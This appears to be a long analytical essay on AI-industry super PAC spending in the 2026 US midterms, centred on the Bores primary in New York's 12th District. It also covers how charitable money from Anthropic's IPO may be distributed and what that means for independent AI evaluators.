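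Bankman-Fried had also hoped to make crypto a force in elections. Other crypto companies took up that project after his arrest, and by 2024 they had succeeded, according to Fortune (2024). Their main super PAC, Fairshake, built a very large fund, attacked candidates who wanted strict rules for crypto and gave money to friendly ones in both parties. Its allies' ads in the most important races did not mention crypto.

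Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, lost his seat that year, and Fairshake took the credit. Whether or not it deserved the credit, it could influence other legislators as long as they believed it might unseat them too.

Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and other investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 to influence AI policy through election spending. They modelled it openly on Fairshake, and the two groups share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Its main committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The group wants light regulation and a national standard that would override stricter state laws.

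Leading the Future cited more than $100 million at its launch. Its main committee's filings show $75.1 million in contributions, nearly all from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections.

### Public First and its donors

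Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in November 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. Public First Action supports safety rules, more disclosure by AI companies and stronger oversight. Like Leading the Future, it has a super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. It also has a bipartisan super PAC called Public First. Public First Action itself is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors.

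Anthropic publicly identified itself as a donor. It gave $20 million in February 2026, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy (WYSU, 2026), and announced another $20 million in July. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the money on elections. The money could still help fund campaign ads indirectly, because using it to pay staff and pollsters would leave the group with more of its other money for ads.

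By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only the first $20 million by then, so about $60 million had come from other donors.

Campaign filings can't establish that Public First is effective altruism's election arm, because donors have to state their employer but not their philosophy. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists 15 people who gave to the bipartisan or the Democratic committee by the end of September. Six who worked at Anthropic gave $3.25 million of the $4.15 million that came from named individuals. Dario Amodei gave $1 million. The nine donors from outside Anthropic included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta.

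Amodei's past involvement in effective altruism is well documented, though he rejects the label. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, written when only six individuals had given directly, describes those donors as coming from the effective altruism and AI safety communities, without saying which donors came from which. So about seven of the 15 have a reported link to one community or the other, but only Amodei has one specifically to effective altruism. One of the six, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending.

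Outsiders cannot tell what philosophy the largest donors hold. Public First Action passed $16.4 million to the same two committees without naming its source, and if it kept to Anthropic's condition, none of that money came from Anthropic. Transformer found this ironic in a group whose top policy issue is transparency. Leading the Future names the donors to its super PACs but is less open about where the money goes. According to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026), a complaint to the Federal Election Commission accuses its two party committees of sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence.

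### Why New York's 12th District?

Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat that the party's nominee was almost certain to win. That November, Leading the Future announced that it would stop him and would do the same to candidates elsewhere who got in the way of American leadership in AI.

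Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have hardly any effect on AI law. But whichever side won the seat could use the result to impress other politicians, she said.

The ads attacked Bores mainly for working at Palantir, a data company with government contracts, with little criticism of his AI law. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, had donated to Leading the Future's network. By mid-February the attacks had cost $1.1 million, and Public First spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In March each side showed reporters a poll suggesting that its own ads were working.

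Two smaller groups also spent money to support Bores. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who wants AI regulated, funded one of them, You Can Push Back. The other, a local committee called Dream NYC, worked only on this race. A watchdog group thought Dream NYC was close enough to Bores's campaign to raise concerns about illegal coordination.

Published totals for the race range from $21 million to more than $40 million because they count different things:

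| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $8.2 million | Leading the Future, against Bores |
| $15.0 million | Public First's Democratic committee, for Bores |
| $19 million | All the groups that favour AI safety rules, for Bores, as counted in June |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First together, by Sledge's count |
| $27 million | All the AI groups on both sides, as counted in June |
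| Over $40 million | All outside spending in the race, whatever its source |

The first two rows add up to $23.2 million, about $2 million more than Sledge's figure for the same two networks. Citation Needed's tracker also gives a lower figure for Public First ($13.2 million), so the gap probably comes from how people count its filings. By any of these counts, Bores had far more AI money behind him than against him.

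Bores still lost on June 23, finishing a close second in a field of five to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

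### Who won in Manhattan?

Leading the Future got the result it had paid for, but its statement on election night didn't mention Bores. A person familiar with its plans said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, thought it wasn't crazy to argue that the group should have supported Bores, since Lasher, unlike Bores, wants a moratorium on new data centres.

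Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because donors had shown they would defend a politician the industry attacked. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Politico, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

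Calvin's account is plausible, but Bores's rise doesn't prove it. He got publicity from the attacks and from millions of dollars' worth of friendly ads at the same time, and most candidates become better known during a campaign anyway. The result is also poor evidence that attack ads work, because the favourite won. The race does show that Leading the Future could no longer expect to outspend its target, and the threat to outspend people was the main thing it had copied from Fairshake.

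### The November results

AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of this, and Public First spent at least $23 million, more than half of it for Bores. The groups had spent most of the money by the summer. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their spending had gone to contested general election races.

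These are the main competitive races in which the two networks had spent money, in the primary or afterwards:

| Network | Candidate it favoured | Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Darline Graham (Republican) | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Montana, 1st District | $590,000 | Lost |
| Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 | Lost |
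| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Florida, 25th District | $260,000 | Won |
| Public First | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 | Lost |
| Public First | Scott Singer (Republican) | Florida, 25th District | $857,000 | Lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 | Won |
| Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 | Won |

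Leading the Future backed the losing side in three of its four races here, and Public First did so in two of its four. Leading the Future spent 96% of its money in these races on losing candidates, compared with 68% for Public First. The two groups backed opposite sides only in Florida, where Leading the Future's candidate won.

But the candidates' party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. Democrats took control of Congress that night. They won six of these seven races, and in the seventh, Nebraska, the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Both networks had backed several Republicans in a bad year for the party. A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

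In Colorado, Public First used a trick from Oregon. Besides attacking Rutinel's opponent openly, it sent some of its spending through a committee that supports Latino candidates, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. Rutinel, who won, has ties to effective altruism, which makes him closer than Bores to a successor to Flynn.

### How to win nine races out of ten

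Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It did not dwell on the losing candidates it had backed. Leading the Future emphasized its allies. It had advertised a string of primary wins in the spring, and in July its spokesman said it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

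A super PAC can have a high win rate without changing any election result. Suppose it spends $10,000 supporting each of 90 candidates who are certain to win, and $5 million supporting each of two candidates who lose close races. Its candidates would have won 90 of 92 races, or 98%, even though 92% of its money went to the two who lost.

Fairshake did something similar in 2026, when it told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they had won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had gone to candidates who lost. Sherrod Brown, whose defeat in 2024 had made Fairshake feared, returned to the Senate despite $64 million of crypto money spent to keep him out.

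Critics of the AI industry like to quote White's broader tally. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races the morning after the vote and found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine. Most of that money came from crypto, so the tally shows little about AI money. It also puts both AI camps on the same side, although White notes that the industry's groups probably didn't regard Rutinel's win as theirs.

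Leading the Future can fairly reply that the real contest for a seat that is safe in November can be the primary. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that American Mission had helped three candidates win crowded Republican primaries in Texas. American Mission paid for nearly half of all the ads supporting one of them, Chris Gober. Political scientists tend to doubt that money decides elections, but *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* quotes a view that it matters somewhat more for candidates whom voters don't know. A few hundred thousand dollars in a crowded primary may therefore have had more effect than the $5 million spent in South Carolina. However, Fortune (2026) reports that AI and crypto groups spent heavily in the Illinois primaries in March and often lost.

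### What voters thought of AI

On the day of the 2026 midterms, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Data centres use land, water and electricity, and people can object to having one nearby without any view about whether AI will kill everyone. In South Carolina the Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits this kind of anger with helping Democrats in key races. It may well have helped Andrews, but Democrats also won Senate seats where AI was a much smaller issue.

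The candidates' results are less informative, partly because the AI groups' ads rarely mentioned AI. Someone who voted against Bores because of Palantir wasn't voting against the RAISE Act, which the winner had also supported. Polls suggest that most voters dislike AI but don't think about it much at election time. In an NBC poll in March, 57% said its risks outweighed its benefits. The research firm Blue Rose found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue it tracked, but still ranked 29th of 39.

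Neither network showed that it could reliably elect or defeat candidates, and some of the people closest to the funding recognized this. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, which it can use in the next election.

Its effect on politicians who never became targets is much harder to see. Carson believes that pressure from his side made OpenAI keep its distance from Leading the Future. But by the summer OpenAI had also come to support tougher state laws and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, for other reasons. The Utah Republican Doug Fiefia campaigned openly against AI super PACs after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he won his state senate race, but a legislator who gave in to the same pressure would have had no reason to tell anyone.

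## Where will the fortunes made at Anthropic go?

The $40 million that Anthropic gave Public First in 2026 is a tiny fraction of what the company, its staff and its founders have promised to charity. They promised shares, which got a public price on November 18 in Anthropic's initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the general public). Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

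For years, Anthropic's first investors held shares that were hard to sell. The shares now have a public price, and early owners can sell them once restrictions expire. Charities could receive the money in three ways, which differ a lot in how firmly the money is committed.

### The company's own fund

In October Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company owns the fund outright and chose not to make it a charity, so that the fund can switch between different kinds of giving. It might make large donations to non-profits or give money directly to particular groups of people. Anthropic's main example of a problem the fund could work on is the damage AI may do to people's jobs. The company says the fund won't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

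The fund has 846.8 million shares, which were 5% of the company in June and worth $70.3 billion at the offer price. On December 4 the share price was about 45% higher, at roughly $120, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that price the fund was worth about $102 billion.

Anthropic's board, most of whose members the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose, may add another 2% of the company to the fund whenever the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline, but it doesn't have to. The baseline is reportedly the offer price, so the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share, a few per cent above the December 4 price. If the board made that addition, the fund would gain about 339 million shares and be worth about $148 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price would have slightly more than doubled its value.

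Anthropic has already put the shares into the fund, so this is firmer than a promise, but it still controls them. An American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but this fund is a company and has no such obligation. For a foundation with $70 billion, 5% would be $3.5 billion, more than five times what Open Philanthropy directed in 2024. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or who would get the money. Anthropic has since promised more details in the coming months but has set no date for the first payments.

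### Employees' shares and the match

About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme for donating their shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. If someone who joined early pledges 1,000 shares, charity gets 4,000, worth $332,000 at the offer price. The extra shares dilute everybody else's holdings, a cost to investors that The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* highlighted before the sale.

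TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion in shares, which would draw $53 billion in matching shares. That is an average match of 2.3 to one, so about 65% of the pledged shares must qualify for the higher rate. Most of this money would therefore come from the longest-serving employees.

The employees choose the charities. Many will first put their shares into donor-advised funds, which makes the gift irrevocable. Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days after the offering, until mid-May 2027 unless the company's first-quarter results end the restriction sooner. Many can't give away most of their shares before then either. Donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so a charity could wait years after the donation to receive the money.

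### The founders' promise

Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. The Associated Press valued that 80% at $112 billion at the offer price. That implies the founders together own about $140 billion in shares and would still have an average of $4 billion each after the donations.

Nothing obliges the founders to keep their pledges. The company's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, the timing or the recipients. They also have to wait the longest to sell their shares, up to a year from the offering, though they may be able to sell some after about six months. Publicly going back on the promise would embarrass a founder, but a founder could put off giving for thirty years without breaking it.

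### What the $156 billion leaves out

The most widely quoted total for all this is TechCrunch's $156 billion, which assumes a share price of about $95. It counts the fund, the employees' pledged shares and the match. It leaves out the founders' $112 billion, the largest single amount and the least certain. Here are the same holdings at three prices:

| Billions of dollars | $83 (offer) | $95 (TechCrunch) | About $120 (December 4) |
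|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 80 | 102 |
| Employees' pledged shares | 20 | 23 | 29 |
| Anthropic's match | 46 | 53 | 67 |
| **Total** | **136** | **156** | **198** |
| Founders' pledge, not in the total | 112 | 128 | 162 |

Every figure in the table is calculated as if charities could sell at the market price. The fund alone owns almost as many shares as Anthropic sold in the offering, so it would have to sell slowly to avoid driving the price down.

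### How much will follow effective altruist priorities?

The early employees are the best reason to think that much of the money will go to charity. Most of them came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and the longest-serving staff get the most generous match on donations. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, cites a former employee who remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on his answer, but left before he received any shares. The journalist Jasmine Sun spoke to dozens of employees for the New York Times and found that their conversations about the offering were most often about where to donate. According to Shultz, some have reportedly suggested that they will give to effective altruist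 organisations.

Some of the founders have thought about giving in this way since they were students. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, recalls a car journey on which he and Dario Amodei discussed which charitable causes could do the most good, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Few effective altruists would rank Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children, among the best causes, but the Treasury secretary said in November that at least one founder also plans to donate to them.

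The company's own giving looks even less like theirs. Anthropic has promised $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy drive. These are good causes, but a cause-neutral donor would question limiting the money to the area around the company's office. Another $150 million pays for Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers at non-profits. Fortune (2026) reports that the host organisations also get free credits to use Claude, so the programme introduces possible customers to the product. The Public Benefit Fund may well follow the same pattern, since Anthropic describes it mainly in terms of American-style labour problems and large traditional non-profits.

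The employees' money is the most likely to reach effective altruist causes. The founders' money may or may not, and the fund's probably won't unless it is governed very differently from how its publicity describes.

Even a small fraction of this money would be a lot by the movement's standards. If a tenth of the employees' shares and the match went to effective altruist causes, spread over ten years, that would be about $660 million a year at the offer price, roughly what Open Philanthropy directed to all causes in 2024.

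Many organisations want to advise the new donors, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. Outside effective altruism, Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, and Daffy, one of the companies that provide donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, expects the staff to give faster than earlier generations did.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan notes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that this is a projection and assumes OpenAI will go public as well. The figure also covers giving to every cause, including universities and opera houses. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had earlier estimated at least $37 billion a year.

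The early investors have said less about their plans. The non-profit that now holds Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's stake is still unnamed, so outsiders can't tell what it will fund. Jaan Tallinn's public comments have mostly been about the danger of AI.

### Can the charities spend it?

Peter Singer calls the offering a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. Global health can absorb large sums because the work is mostly buying and delivering existing products. But $100 billion would not all save lives as cheaply as bednets do now, since the places where nets save the most lives would have enough of them long before the money ran out. Donors could then fund vaccines, clean water or cash for very poor families, and still do far more good than most charity does.

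AI safety is harder to expand quickly. Stephen McAleese counted only about 1,100 people working on it full-time in 2025. If they received the whole $660 million a year from the example above, each would get $600,000 a year. Much of the money could pay for computing power, which safety researchers outside the companies never have enough of, and higher salaries would help non-profits compete with OpenAI and Anthropic for staff. After that, donors would need many more people worth funding, and training them takes years.

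Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The historian Benjamin Soskis expects people who got rich from AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors, because they think the technology could soon go very well or very badly. But he says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### Who will check on Anthropic?

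The most awkward use of the money would be to pay people to find fault with Anthropic. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The Forum said companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped who funded and staffed the group's members and argued that many don't meet that standard. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities that help start evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators.

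Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the inspectors. Few people would trust the inspections, and evidence from medicine supports their distrust. A Cochrane review that Bak-Coleman links to found that studies sponsored by a drug's manufacturer tend to reach more favourable conclusions than other studies.

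The comparison is inexact because a drug company pays for trials of its own drug and often helps design them, whereas Moskovitz doesn't run Anthropic and Coefficient Giving doesn't write its grantees' reports. The map shows only that the connections exist. To find out whether they matter, someone would have to check whether evaluators with this funding judge Anthropic more favorably than they judge its rivals, or more favorably than other evaluators do.

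The movement's ties to Anthropic have not silenced everyone. Guidelight, Bak-Coleman's main example, sets safety standards for AI companies, and its chief executive, Page Hedley, has worked for OpenAI, the think tank CSET and Longview. Yet Guidelight's other co-founder, Steven Adler, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day trading began, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. But all of this happened before most of the new money had reached anyone, and an organisation with a $20 million Anthropic-funded budget has more to lose than a protester.

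Defenders also point out that donors such as Moskovitz have given their shares to charity and can no longer profit from them. Bak-Coleman anticipates this answer and considers it irrelevant, because the public has to be able to trust the whole arrangement, whatever each donor's motives. I think Bak-Coleman is right, and the problem goes beyond appearances. At the offer price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce the value of the Public Benefit Fund by $7 billion. A safety group that depends on such money knows that a seriously damaging report about Anthropic could shrink next year's grants for everyone in its field, even if no donor complained.

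The simplest remedy is for charities to sell their Anthropic shares as soon as they can and diversify. A funder without shares has no financial reason to protect the company. Evaluators could also ask for several years' funding in advance, or turn down gifts from anyone connected with the companies they inspect. Those that turned down such gifts would need other funding, probably from governments, which have so far provided much less than the work needs.

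Owning shares won't give charities much control over Anthropic. The matching shares carry no votes. The company's filing also includes two agreements that permanently give Amodei the votes of two charities' shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Those charities therefore can't use their votes to ask Anthropic to slow down.

### Private money, public choices

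Shultz objects to the donors' confidence that they know better than everyone else where their money should go. Stock, who is more suspicious of their reasoning, thinks utilitarians can easily convince themselves that whatever suits them is good for the world. She cites critics who accuse effective altruists of having justified mansions as a way to attract more rich donors.

Anyone who gives away billions of dollars has this kind of power, including people who give to hospitals and museums. Effective altruists publish their reasons more often than most donors, so others can dispute them. If the employees gave nothing, the money would mostly stay in private hands. But gifts of shares usually cut an American donor's tax bill, so the public pays for part of them without choosing the cause.

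The Public Benefit Fund raises a harder version of the problem. If AI puts millions of people out of work, Anthropic could decide which of them to help and how much to give them, after helping to cause the job losses. Voters normally expect to settle such questions through taxes and benefits. A company's gift may arrive faster and would be very welcome to those who got it, but the people left out couldn't vote out whoever made the decision.

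### One share price

Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and closed as low as $87.64 in its first three trading days. Thomas Terrats writes in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that it fell below the offer price within a week of its debut, before rising in early December. The $156 billion reported by TechCrunch had fallen by $12 billion by the following Monday. People who remember the Future Fund will find this uncomfortable, because that fund also promised grants from a fortune held mostly in one man's companies.

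The resemblance to FTX is limited because Anthropic's shares, unlike FTX's customer deposits, belong to the people giving them away, and thousands of investors set their price every day. Charities can also sell the shares and keep the cash whatever happens to the company afterwards. A similar failure could still occur if groups hire staff in the winter of 2026 by counting on gifts that nobody can make until the spring.

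Donors who want to fund AI safety have a respectable argument for keeping some of their shares. The shares will probably be worth most if AI advances very fast, which is also when safety research will be most urgent. A donor who sells everything now may have too little money in the future they were worried about. But the argument fails if the urgent moment comes after an accident at Anthropic, because the shares would collapse just as people wanted to spend more on safety. Keeping shares also gives donors who fund Anthropic's critics a financial interest in Anthropic's success.
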